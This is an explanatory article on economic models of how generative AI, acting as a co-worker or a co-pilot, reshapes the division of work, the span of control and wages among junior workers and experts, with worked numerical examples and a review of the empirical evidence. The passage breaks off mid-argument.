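# Dividing Work Between AI, Junior Workers and Senior Experts: Models and Evidence

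## How work is divided by difficulty, and where AI can enter

In a knowledge hierarchy, people who know less attempt every task first, and people who know more handle what is left over. A call-centre agent passes hard calls to a more experienced colleague, a hospital resident turns to the attending physician, and a consulting analyst turns to a manager and then to a partner. Economists have modelled such arrangements since 2000, mostly to explain wages and how firms are structured. The models can now also be applied to generative AI, which can make the first attempt, advise the person who makes it, or answer questions that used to go to the expert. Each of these uses changes how many juniors and experts a firm wants, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

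### The model before AI

The economist Luis Garicano set out the basic model in 2000. Every task has a difficulty between 0 and 1, which usually nobody knows until someone attempts the task. A person's knowledge level is the hardest difficulty they can solve, and knowledge is cumulative, so they can also solve everything easier. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone at level 0.6 can solve 60% of tasks alone. A first-line worker attempts each task first and escalates the unsolved ones, meaning they pass them up to an expert (called a "manager" or "solver" in some papers). *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) puts these teams into a whole economy, where people differ in skill and the market determines who works with whom.

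First-line workers attempt even tasks far beyond them because they can't tell in advance which ones those are. In the 2005 working-paper version of the same article, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that if workers could easily label a problem they cannot solve, they would take it straight to the person with the right knowledge, and no hierarchy would form. Since they can't, the first attempt filters out easy questions before they reach the people whose time is scarcest. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

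How many first-line workers can one expert support? Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2004), in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, give the simplest derivation. Let each of *n* workers attempt one task per period, and let *z* be their knowledge level. Each gets stuck with probability 1 − *z*, so together they send up *n*(1 − *z*) tasks. Each escalated task uses up a fraction *h* of the expert's period, whether or not the expert turns out to know the answer. This *h* is the helping cost. The expert has one period to give, and a well-run team uses all of it:

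$$h \, n \, (1-z) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}.$$

The span of control, *n*, rises when questions take less time, and it rises at an increasing rate as workers learn more. With *h* = 0.25, an expert can support 4 workers who know nothing, 10 workers at knowledge level 0.6, or 20 at level 0.8. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) starts from the same expression, then adds AI that can make mistakes.

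One expert who can solve everything and ten juniors at level 0.6 complete an average of 1 + 6 = 7 tasks per period working separately, but all 10 as a team. This gain depends on *h* being below 1. At *h* = 1, the expert could support only 2.5 juniors, and the team would complete 2.5 tasks, the same number its members would complete separately.

Evidence from before generative AI fits the model reasonably well. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews a study of French manufacturing firms between 2002 and 2007 by Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, who sorted each firm's staff into as many as four layers. In the vast majority of firms, the higher layers worked fewer hours at higher pay. In four-layer firms, average hourly pay rose from €16.90 at the bottom to €87.66 at the top. The same review covers a study of about 1,000 firms by Bloom and colleagues, who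 separated two kinds of technology. Decisions tended to move up the hierarchy in firms with better communication networks, and down it in firms with tools that make information easier to get. Bloom and colleagues make no causal claim, but the distinction matters because AI could plausibly shorten the expert's part in each question (a lower *h*) or let the first-line worker solve more (a higher *z*).

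### One hundred tasks, with and without AI

Ide and Talamàs distinguish between co-worker AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, and co-pilot AI, which can only advise a person who does the task. They call the first kind autonomous and the second non-autonomous. Their examples of co-workers include the AI that the fintech company Klarna used to automate over 700 customer-service roles. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to a programmer, is a co-pilot. Most products fall somewhere in between. Harvey, a legal tool, automates much routine document review but cannot argue a case in court.

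Suppose a firm has 100 tasks per period, with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1. Juniors solve tasks up to 0.6, experts solve everything, and *h* = 0.25. Without AI, the firm needs 100 juniors, one for each task. They solve 60 tasks and escalate the other 40, which require 40 × 0.25 = 10 experts. The span of control is therefore 10 juniors per expert, which matches the formula.

Now the firm brings in co-worker AI with a knowledge level of 0.4. The AI attempts every task, finishes the 40 easiest and leaves 60 for people, so the firm needs 60 juniors. They solve the 20 tasks between 0.4 and 0.6 and escalate the same 40 as before. The firm still needs 10 experts, so the span falls from 10 to 6. Juniors are as able as before, but they now get stuck on two thirds of their tasks instead of 40%, because the AI has removed tasks they were certain to solve.

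If the AI reaches 0.8, the 20 remaining tasks are all too hard for the juniors, who could only pass them on. If the AI can escalate those tasks itself, the firm needs no juniors and only 20 × 0.25 = 5 experts. So demand for experts stays flat while the AI can solve only tasks that juniors could also solve, because those tasks would never have reached an expert. Demand starts to fall once the AI can solve tasks that are too hard for juniors.

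How a firm arranges the work matters as much as the AI's ability. A firm could have the weaker AI, with ability 0.4, send experts every task it can't solve, which would take 60 × 0.25 = 15 experts and no juniors. Or it could use the stronger AI, with ability 0.8, only as a co-pilot. Juniors would then attempt all 100 tasks, solve 60 alone and another 20 with the AI's advice, and escalate the last 20.

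| Arrangement for 100 tasks | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| AI at 0.4 works first, juniors try the rest | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| AI at 0.4 works first and escalates to experts | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| AI at 0.8 works first and escalates to experts | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AI at 0.8 only advises juniors | 100 | 5 | 20 |

With the weaker AI, a firm that drops its juniors saves 60 junior salaries and pays for 5 more experts. This saves money as long as an expert costs less than twelve times as much as a junior. That condition seems very easy to meet, which is a reason to question the example's assumptions.

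The example assumes that the AI makes no errors, detects exactly where its knowledge ends, costs nothing to run, and can carry out a hard task once an expert has supplied the solution. In practice AI makes errors it doesn't detect, so somebody has to spend time on verification, which means checking the output before anyone uses it. The example also fixes the number of tasks and keeps everyone in the same role, whereas in a market equilibrium wages move and some people change roles. It takes the supply of experts as given, although most experts were once juniors who learned on the easy tasks.

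A less obvious assumption is that problems are ranked by difficulty in the same order for people and AI, so an expert can solve anything a weaker AI can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows people and AI each to solve problems that the other cannot. A hierarchy can then be worthwhile even at a helping cost of 1, because it changes which problems the human handles without changing how many.

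### Why better tools for juniors can mean fewer juniors

AI substitutes for a group of workers if it lowers demand for their labour and complements them if it raises that demand, regardless of how it changes each worker's productivity. Suppose an AI assistant lets each junior attempt two tasks per period instead of one. The 100 tasks then require 50 juniors instead of 100, and still require 10 experts. The assistant has substituted for juniors as a group, even though those who keep their jobs are twice as productive.

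In the framework of Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, AI both takes over tasks that juniors did and raises productivity in ways that save junior labour. Seniority-biased change is technical change that lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

The effect on employment depends on how much more work customers want once it gets cheaper. To keep all 100 juniors alongside that assistant, the firm would need 200 tasks and 20 experts. With co-worker AI at 0.4, it needs about 167 tasks to keep 100 juniors. If work grows only to 110 tasks, the firm employs 66 juniors and 11 experts, so the same AI substitutes for juniors and complements experts.

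The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases, but at the higher elasticity firms grew enough to keep nearly all their people. These results are not a forecast, but they show that we can infer little about jobs from the share of work AI does. New jobs may also appear in other sectors if customers spend what they save on cheaper products there, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs*.

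### Role, seniority and age

The juniors in the 100-task example are first-line workers, but "first-line", "junior" and "young" mean different things. First-line work is a role, while seniority is a person's rank or career stage. A help-desk agent with twenty years' service is still a first-line worker, and a 25-year-old who knows a new technology best may be the expert to whom older colleagues escalate problems.

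The distinction matters because the model concerns roles, which the large datasets don't record. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records to compare age groups, from workers aged 22 to 25 up to a "Senior" group aged 50 and over. Hosseini and Lichtinger use résumés of 65 million US workers to track employment by seniority. Neither dataset shows who tried a task first or who answered the question. If employment of 23-year-olds falls, AI may have taken over first attempts, or employers may have kept the first-line role and begun to fill it with more experienced people, who cope better once the easy tasks are gone.

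### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments that give AI to randomly chosen workers are the best evidence of how it affects a person's output in a given role, but they provide little evidence of how many people the employer will want in that role a year later. Their tasks also tend to be easy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks.

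Logs from working systems come closest to measuring the quantities in the model, such as the share of cases that AI closes, the share it escalates and the time an expert spends on each. But without a comparison group, they can't show what would have happened if AI had not been used.

Payroll and hiring records do count jobs, but they are weak evidence of what causes changes in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review from the US think tank Brookings, lists other differences between occupations that could produce similar patterns, including over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work.

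These studies also need to identify which jobs AI affects. Most use AI exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not how much AI is used. Researchers rely on it because data on actual adoption by occupation remain scarce, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Exposure and use can differ widely, and Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current usage. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, cites work by Yin, Vu and Persico, who found that scores produced with the help of language models shift substantially with the choice of model. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions. However, the measures that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues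 compared converge on high-wage jobs as the more exposed. Even a perfect exposure score would not show whether AI substitutes for workers or complements them. In the table, the AI at 0.8 can do the same 80 tasks in both rows, but the firm employs no juniors in one and 100 in the other.

Company statements and surveys of managers can reveal plans and reasons that payroll data don't. They warrant some suspicion because, as Brookings observes, a chief executive can be prouder of blaming layoffs on AI than of admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

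## Models of a whole labour market with AI as worker or adviser

When many firms replace juniors with AI at once, wages for juniors and experts change across the market, and some people switch roles in response. Ide and Talamàs (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) model the outcome once wages and roles have adjusted. They find that co-worker AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and co-pilot AI the least knowledgeable, although total output is higher with co-worker AI.

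### The assumptions and the five kinds of firm

People have different knowledge levels, which everyone can observe. A solved task is worth 1 and an unsolved task is worth 0. Firms have at most two layers, so a first-line worker can escalate a task only once. The span of control, *n*(*z*), is 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) as before. New firms enter the market until none makes a profit.

In the model, AI converts computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge level, *a*, which is below 1. One unit of computing power replaces one person's time. A co-worker AI at level 0.6 can do exactly what a person at 0.6 can do, including answering other people's questions. This makes five kinds of firm possible. A person or an AI can work alone, a human expert can support either human or AI first-line workers, and an AI expert can support human first-line workers. Using an AI expert to support AI workers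 would be pointless, because it couldn't solve any problem they couldn't.

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more tasks than people and AI together can attempt, so nobody is unemployed. They also assume that there is more computing power than people can usefully work with, so some AI has to work alone. An AI working alone solves a share *a* of its tasks, which is worth *a*. No owner of computing power will rent it to a team for less than that, and a firm that runs AI alone can't afford to pay more. The rent is therefore exactly *a*, whatever job the AI does, even though computing power is abundant.

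A person whose knowledge equals the AI's must then also earn *a*, since a firm could rent the AI instead. Before AI, that person earned more than *a*, provided that helping took little enough time for everyone to work in a team. So the people whose knowledge is closest to the AI's always lose, and any winners are among those who know the least or the most.

The most knowledgeable first-line workers are matched with the most knowledgeable experts. These workers escalate fewer problems, so their expert can support a larger team, where the expert's extra knowledge is more valuable. People who know more than the AI no longer do first-line work in teams. When the AI does first-line work, it is therefore the most knowledgeable first-line worker, and the top experts support it. When the AI serves as an expert, it is the least knowledgeable expert and supports the people who know least.

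### Why basic AI moves people up and advanced AI moves them down

An AI is "basic" if its knowledge level is one that first-line workers had before it arrived, and "advanced" if experts had it.

Basic AI adds cheap first-line labour. First-line wages fall, teams need more experts to answer the extra questions, and the most knowledgeable first-line workers choose to become experts. Advanced AI adds cheap expertise, so teams want more first-line workers to use it, and the least knowledgeable experts go back to first-line work.

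In Ide and Talamàs's model, "expert" refers only to a person's role. When basic AI moves people into expert roles, they know no more than they did before, and they replace better experts who now support AI. Ide and Talamàs show that everyone who remains a first-line worker therefore gets help from someone less knowledgeable than their previous helper.

The same AI can also be basic in one economy and advanced in another. Where communication is better, experts serve larger teams, fewer people are experts, and it takes more knowledge to be one. If knowledge is spread evenly across the population, the threshold for being an expert is 0.764 when *h* = 0.5 and rises to 0.877 when communication is better, at *h* = 0.25. An AI with a knowledge level of 0.8 would be advanced in the first economy, where it would move people down, and basic in the second, where it would move people up. Ide and Talamàs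 suggest that a given AI may be basic in rich countries and advanced in poorer ones.

### A worked example: wages before AI

Suppose that people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that *h* = 1/2. Below some cutoff *c* people are first-line workers, and above it they are experts. The experts' total time must equal the time that escalated tasks use up:

$$\int_0^{c} \tfrac12 (1-u)\,du = 1-c, \quad \text{so} \quad c^2-6c+4=0 \quad \text{and} \quad c = 3-\sqrt5 \approx 0.764.$$

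The same balance holds for each slice of workers, counting from the bottom. Workers between 0 and *z* use up the time of experts between *c* and *m*(*z*), where *m*(*z*) is the level of the expert who helps a worker at *z*:

$$m(z) = c + \frac{z}{2} - \frac{z^2}{4}.$$

Next come the experts' wages. A slightly better expert raises the success rate of a whole team of *n*(*z*) workers, so competition between firms makes the expert's wage rise at the rate *n*(*z*) per unit of the expert's own knowledge. Moving up the workers' scale by a small step *dz* moves us up the experts' scale by *h*(1 − *z*)*dz*. Multiplying the two gives *n*(*z*)*h*(1 − *z*)*dz*, which is just *dz*. An expert's wage therefore rises one for one with the knowledge of the workers they help:

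$$w(m(z)) = w(c) + z.$$

Because firms make no profit, a first-line worker gets the expected value of the task, *m*(*z*), minus the cost of the expert time it uses:

$$w(z) = m(z) - \tfrac12(1-z)\,\big(w(c)+z\big).$$

A person at the cutoff must earn the same in either role. Setting *z* = *c* in the last equation, where *m*(*c*) = 1, gives *w*(*c*) ≈ 0.814. The least knowledgeable person earns 0.764 − 0.814/2 ≈ 0.357, and the most knowledgeable earns 0.814 + 0.764 ≈ 1.58.

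### The same market with co-worker AI

When a basic co-worker AI at knowledge level 0.425 is introduced, people below 0.425 remain first-line workers, people between 0.425 and a new cutoff *x* work alone, and everyone above *x* is an expert. The least knowledgeable expert would earn the same working alone, and so earns *x*. By the same reasoning as before, the best expert who still helps people has knowledge *x* + 0.167 and earns *x* + 0.425.

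That expert must be indifferent between helping people and supporting AI. An expert can support *n*(0.425) ≈ 3.48 AI workers. Each one succeeds as often as the expert's own knowledge allows and costs 0.425 to rent. So

$$3.48\,(x + 0.167 - 0.425) = x + 0.425, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x \approx 0.533.$$

The least knowledgeable person now gets help from an expert with a knowledge level of 0.533, who earns 0.533 and spends half their time on each such worker. The worker's wage is therefore 0.533 − 0.533/2 ≈ 0.267, a quarter less than before. The most knowledgeable person supports 3.48 AI workers, solves everything they can't, and earns 3.48 × (1 − 0.425) = 2.

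With an advanced AI at level 0.85, the least knowledgeable people use the AI as their expert. A person at level 0 succeeds 85% of the time and needs half a unit of computing power, which costs 0.425, so the wage is 0.85 − 0.425 = 0.425. The most knowledgeable person supports 13.3 AI workers and keeps 0.15 on each, so the top wage is again 2. It is 1/*h* for any AI below level 1, because a more capable AI leaves the expert a smaller margin on each AI worker but lets the expert support proportionally more of them.

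Ide and Talamàs split such wage changes into a match effect, from having a more or less knowledgeable adviser, and a share effect, from keeping more or less of the team's output. Before AI, the least knowledgeable worker had an expert at 0.764 and kept 46.7% of the output. With basic AI, the expert is only at 0.533, which would cut the wage to 0.249 if the worker's share stayed the same. But the share rises to 50%, because the new experts earn no more than they could make alone, so the wage is 0.267. With advanced AI, the match improves to 0.85 and the share again rises to 50%, so both effects raise the wage. In this example, the least knowledgeable people earn the same as before AI when the AI's level is about 0.714, a little below the old expert threshold.

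Before basic AI, the top expert supported 8.5 people with a knowledge level of 0.764 and kept 0.186 of each task's value after paying them. With basic AI, the expert supports only 3.5 much less knowledgeable AI workers but keeps 0.575 of each task's value. The expert gains because AI labour is cheap, even though the team gets less done.

Basic AI nearly doubles the share of people in expert roles, from 23.6% to 46.7%, but everyone with ability below about 0.61 earns less than before. Someone at 0.6, for example, moves from first-line work to an expert role and earns about 2% less. (A December 2024 draft by Ide and Talamàs puts the cutoff for gaining at 0.48. This looks like an error, because a person at 0.48 would then work alone and earn 0.48, down from 0.61 before AI.) With advanced AI, people below 0.63 and above 0.95 gain, while the more able first-line workers and most of the former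 experts lose.

In the same draft, Ide and Talamàs also show that basic AI makes firms smaller and less productive, while sufficiently advanced AI creates very large firms with hardly any staff. In their example, the largest firm completes 8.5 tasks per period before AI, 3.5 with basic AI, and 13.3 with advanced AI, when it employs one person.

### The same market with co-pilot AI

A co-pilot can't attempt tasks, so any computing power that nobody consults is idle. The rent on computing power therefore falls to zero, and workers who use an AI adviser keep everything they produce. The least knowledgeable person then earns a wage equal to the AI's level, 0.425 with the weaker AI and 0.85 with the stronger one. The other figures in the table come from solving the same wage equations.

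| | Before AI | Co-worker at 0.425 | Co-worker at 0.85 | Co-pilot at 0.425 | Co-pilot at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable | 0.357 | 0.267 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| People in expert roles | 24% | 47% | 15% | 19% | 2% |

Co-pilots raise wages at the bottom, because they help the least skilled workers without competing with them for first-line work, and lower wages at the top, because they compete with experts as advisers. Compared with the market before AI, co-pilots always move people out of expert roles, while co-workers can move people into or out of them, depending on the AI's level.

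Output is still higher with co-worker AI because firms could use it purely as an adviser, producing everything that a co-pilot allows, but can also use the computing power that would otherwise sit idle. If there is enough computing power for three AI agents per person, which is easily enough to count as "abundant" in this example, and AI is at 0.85, output per person is about 3.26 with co-workers and 0.87 with co-pilots. The owners of the computing power receive 2.55 of the 3.26 as rent.

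So the output result is a poor guide to how workers do as a group. At level 0.425 the average wage is higher with the co-worker, but at 0.85 it is considerably higher with the co-pilot. Ide and Talamàs describe regulating AI autonomy as a trade-off between output and inequality. In the example, there is also a trade-off at the higher level between wages and computer owners' income. A government could in principle allow co-workers and redistribute the rent, but the model does not include taxes.

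### What happens when AI outnumbers the tasks

These results depend heavily on the assumption that work never runs out. Ide and Talamàs show in an extension that if computing power exceeds the available tasks, everyone less knowledgeable than a co-worker AI becomes unemployed. In the example with evenly spread knowledge, that would be 42.5% of people under the weaker AI and 85% under the stronger one. People more knowledgeable than the AI would still have work as experts on the tasks it can't solve.

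Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, looks more closely at the case where tasks are the scarce resource. The rent of co-worker AI falls to zero, and a task that AI can attempt is worth *a* to whoever controls it. Most of the income then goes to the people who control these tasks. With co-pilot AI, the same abundance of AI causes no unemployment, because every task still requires a person. All income goes to labour, and wages become more similar.

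Whether tasks stay scarce depends on the cost of creating more of them, which Garicano calls the "packaging cost". This is the cost of turning a messy need into a job that AI can attempt, including specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If this cost, *C*, is below the AI's level, *a*, entrepreneurs create tasks until they absorb the spare computing power, and the AI's rent settles at *a* − *C*. If *C* is *a* or more, they stop creating tasks, and the people below the AI's level are left out. With *a* at 0.85 and *C* at 0.30, the rent is 0.55.

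This is fairly weak reassurance. Someone at 0.85, whom the AI can replace exactly, would also earn 0.55, so the result keeps wages positive without keeping them high. It also relies on a constant packaging cost, so that entrepreneurs never run out of needs worth packaging, although AI could itself make packaging cheaper. Garicano uses radiology to show how much autonomy matters. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but in September 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to real-world variation and legal liability, which keep a person involved in every case.

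In Wang and Wong's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, unemployment can arise even without a shortage of tasks, because workers and employers have to search for each other. AI learns from workers and raises their productivity, but displaces them if they and their employer fail to renegotiate. In one possible long-run outcome, AI has limited capability, and both job creation and unemployment are higher. Ide and Talamàs's model can't produce this result, because everyone in it who leaves one role immediately finds another.

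### How far the results depend on the other assumptions

In models with a single scale of knowledge, the AI is a perfect substitute for the person at its own level, so that person always loses. *The Turing Valley* drops the single scale and has no such person. If a real AI is strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, its effect on wages is probably more spread out, and it is unclear whether to call the AI basic or advanced.

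In this model, as in the 100-task example, nobody has to check the AI's work. Suppose instead that the top expert had to spend as long checking each output of the AI at 0.425 as answering an escalated question. The expert could then support 2 AI workers instead of 3.48 and, at the same rent, would earn 2 × 0.575 = 1.15, less than the 1.58 from supporting people before AI. With the AI at 0.85, the expert would earn only 0.30. So if checking is slow, experts may not benefit from co-worker AI.

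The result that top experts always gain fails when the AI reaches level 1. At 0.999, a person at level 1 can support 2,000 AI workers, keep 0.001 on each and earn 2. At exactly 1, the AI never needs help. Under the same equations, the most knowledgeable person then earns 1, down from 1.58 before AI, and the least knowledgeable earns 0.5. Ide and Talamàs confirm that the most knowledgeable necessarily lose in this case. The sudden drop seems partly an artefact, because the top wage stays at 2 right up to the limit only if demand for the last unsolved tasks is unlimited. But it shows that top experts gain only as long as they can do something the AI can't. AI can also harm them when the helping cost is high, above *h* = 0.75 in the evenly spread example.

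The two-layer limit matters mostly for co-pilots. A worker who asks the AI can't then ask a person, so people only slightly below the AI's level prefer to ask a person, who is more likely to know the answer. In the example, only the bottom 10% of people use a co-pilot at level 0.425, and nobody would use one below 0.357. This doesn't fit well with how people use such tools, since asking an AI first usually takes very little time and doesn't rule out asking a colleague later. Ide and Talamàs note that if firms could have any number of layers, and asking took none of the worker's time, everyone below the AI's level would consult it. Even then, the least knowledgeable would prefer co-pilots and the most knowledgeable would prefer co-workers.

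Finally, the model holds people's knowledge fixed, as the 100-task example did, so it can't show whether the next generation would learn enough to become experts if they did less first-line work.

### Trade between countries

Ide and Talamàs, in work summarised in *Transformative AI and Firms* (Talamàs, 2026), extend the model to let firms form teams across borders. They find that basic AI reduces offshoring, while more advanced AI increases it. This fits the way roles move within a single market. A basic AI can do the first-line work that a firm used to send abroad, while an advanced one makes first-line workers more valuable wherever they live.

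A worldwide restriction on AI autonomy again lowers both wage inequality and output. But most of the relevant computing power is in advanced economies, and Talamàs concludes that countries without it can't meaningfully regulate autonomy. So a country whose workers would do better with AI co-pilots may have little say in whether the firms they deal with use AI co-workers.

### A rival view of which tasks people keep

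*Genius on Demand*, by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, divides work into routine and frontier tasks instead of modelling a chain of escalation. In Garicano's summary, a planner assigns each piece of work to either people or AI "geniuses". When AI is abundant and effective, it displaces routine workers and people shift to frontier tasks.

This conflicts with Ide and Talamàs's model, where advanced AI moves some experts back to routine work. The results differ partly because the models define hard tasks differently. In the hierarchy, workers make first attempts because nobody can tell in advance which tasks are hard, and better experts make those attempts more productive. A planner who can recognise a frontier task has much less need for first attempts. Which account is more accurate may therefore depend on how well firms can sort work before anyone starts on it. If they can sort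 it well, cheap AI expertise creates little new demand for human first-line workers.

### The evidence the authors offer

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between co-workers and co-pilots to explain an apparent contradiction between experiments and job advertisements. Experiments mostly find that AI helps less able workers most. But Berger and colleagues found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell markedly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while postings for executives rose. The experiments involve co-pilots, whereas Ide and Talamàs read the change in postings as a sign that firms regard generative AI more as a basic co-worker.

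The explanation is plausible but a little too convenient. The ChatGPT of late 2022 could answer questions but do hardly any work unsupervised, so judged on its abilities alone it was a co-pilot. If we decide which kind of AI a study concerns only after seeing who gained, the model can fit almost any finding. Ide and Talamàs seem aware of this problem. In a November 2025 presentation, they propose measuring an AI's "Action Quotient" so that researchers can control for autonomy. The evidence also covers only part of the model's prediction. In the model, basic AI displaces first-line workers, who all find other roles, many of them as experts. A fall in entry-level postings is consistent with the displacement, but testing whether those workers found other roles would require data on where they went.

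Ide and Talamàs have thinner evidence on reorganisation. Litera, a legal technology vendor, surveyed over 200 mergers-and-acquisitions lawyers in 2022, and most agreed that automating routine work lets junior lawyers take on more complex work. In investment banking, Beane and Anthony observed junior analysts becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over work that used to involve the juniors. Ide and Talamàs call both cases anecdotal, but the cases match the predictions for basic AI that some first-line workers move up and the rest lose access to the best experts.

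One study that seemed to support the co-worker result is no longer usable. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported in 2024 that an AI tool in a materials laboratory had helped the best scientists far more than the others. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. Ide and Talamàs do not cite the study in the 20 May 2025 version of their article, and none of their theoretical results depends on it.

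## Models in which AI makes mistakes and people must check it

An AI that stops when a task is too hard for it does little harm, because the task goes to a person. Wrong answers that look right are harder to deal with, because someone has to read all the answers to find the bad ones and has to know enough to recognise them. How this checking affects juniors and experts depends largely on whose time it takes.

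Xu, Hou, Chen and Xie add AI errors to the knowledge hierarchy in the March 2026 version of *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. They consider four arrangements, in which AI does the juniors' easier tasks, helps juniors with tasks beyond their knowledge, answers juniors' questions in the expert's place, or helps the expert answer faster. In their model, a single firm faces fixed wages and chooses how knowledgeable its juniors should be, whereas in Ide and Talamàs's model wages adjust across the market.

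### When juniors check the AI's work

A person with knowledge *z* earns *w* + *kz*²/2. With *w* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.8, a junior who knows nothing earns 0.25 and an expert, who can solve everything, earns 0.65. If helping with a task takes 0.5 of an expert's period, hiring juniors who know 0.01 more saves 0.005 of a period per task, worth 0.00325, but the firm pays each junior about 0.008*z* more. The saving equals the extra wage at *z* = 0.41. For 100 tasks, the firm then needs 100 juniors and 29.7 experts, a span of control of 3.37 juniors per expert.

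Now let AI do every task up to difficulty *a*, and get 10% of them wrong. Juniors check each output, which takes 0.4 of a period, and spend another 0.8 redoing each bad one. Finding and fixing an error takes longer than doing the task by hand, but errors are rare enough that the average AI task uses only 0.48 of a period. Junior time per task, *T*, falls to

$$T = (1-a) + a\,(0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8) = 1 - 0.52a.$$

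The firm's preferred knowledge level becomes 0.406/*T*. But Xu and colleagues assume that people can only check work they could have done themselves, so the level can't be lower than *a*.

| Tasks the AI covers | Required junior knowledge | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 100 | 29.7 | 3.37 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 84.4 | 25.9 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 68.8 | 20.0 | 3.44 |
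| 90% | 0.90 | 53.2 | 5.0 | 10.64 |

At first, the number of juniors falls by 16% and the number of experts by 13%. Between 30% and 60% coverage, the number of experts falls faster, by 23% against 18% for juniors, and after that it collapses. Xu and colleagues describe early demand for experts as largely unchanged, which slightly understates the 13% fall here. The span also narrows so little at first that a firm might not notice.

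Experts lose work only because the firm hires better juniors. If juniors stayed at 0.41, the firm would still need 29.7 experts, for the same reason as with the weaker AI in the 100-task example.

The expert layer can disappear with other parameter values. If helping takes 0.8 and checking takes 0.5, the firm wants juniors who can solve everything once the AI covers about 83% of tasks, so they are no longer junior in the usual sense.

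### Why more reliable AI raises the skill demanded of juniors

In this arrangement, checkers need more knowledge when the AI is more reliable. With AI covering 30% of tasks, required knowledge is 0.43 if the AI is wrong half the time, 0.48 if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.50 if it is never wrong.

When the AI is more reliable, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. There is less rework, so the firm pays for fewer junior hours, and each improvement in junior knowledge adds less to the total wage bill. The improvement still saves the same amount of expert time, because the questions juniors escalate concern tasks the AI doesn't attempt.

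So most of the rise is unrelated to how difficult checking is. In the example, the rule that juniors must know at least as much as the AI takes effect only once the AI covers about 58% of tasks. Beyond that point, the AI's reach determines the requirement, and its reliability no longer affects it.

### When AI assists juniors or works at the expert's level

The other three arrangements lower the knowledge required of juniors. With co-pilot AI, a junior can attempt tasks beyond their level but can't tell whether the result is right, so an expert has to check it. Checking and occasional correction take 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the expert's period, compared with 0.5 for answering a question. Each gap in a junior's knowledge therefore takes up less of an expert's time, so the firm hires juniors who know less.

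If AI answers the questions instead, experts check the work it has guided, which again takes 0.45 units of time per task. The knowledge juniors need drops from 0.41 to 0.37 when the firm adopts the AI, and it stays at 0.37 if the AI becomes able to answer harder questions. This is because a slightly less knowledgeable junior adds one more AI-guided task for an expert to check, and that check takes the same time however many harder questions the AI can answer. Only more reliable AI or faster checking lowers the requirement further.

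Finally, AI can help experts respond, for instance by drafting a solution. If it saves 60% of the consultation time but fails in 10% of cases, the average question takes (1 − 0.6 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.25 of a period instead of 0.5. Because each question takes less expert time, the firm can hire juniors who ask many questions.

| Arrangement, with AI capability set at 0.6 | Required junior knowledge | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
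|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.41 | 100 | 29.7 | 3.37 |
| AI does juniors' tasks | 0.60 | 68.8 | 20.0 | 3.44 |
| AI assists juniors | 0.38 | 100 | 29.1 | 3.44 |
| AI answers for the expert | 0.37 | 100 | 30.5 | 3.27 |
| AI assists the expert | 0.20 | 100 | 19.9 | 5.02 |

Only the directions in this table are comparable across rows, because a capability of 0.6 means different things in different rows. It means 60% of tasks when AI does the work or answers questions, 60% of the gap in a junior's knowledge when AI assists juniors, and 60% of consultation time when AI assists experts.

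The last three arrangements let firms hire less knowledgeable juniors, which Xu and colleagues argue broadens access to knowledge work. But the model has one junior per task, so none of these arrangements creates an extra junior job unless the firm gets more work. The result for AI that assists juniors can also reverse. In an extension, the AI speeds up tasks that juniors could already do. If the speedup is large enough, the firm wants juniors who know more, because the AI can speed up more of their work.

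Xu and colleagues' claim that the span first narrows and then widens in all four arrangements also needs qualifying. With no AI, and in the two arrangements where AI assists somebody, the span in this example equals

$$n = \frac{0.8125}{z\,(1-z)}.$$

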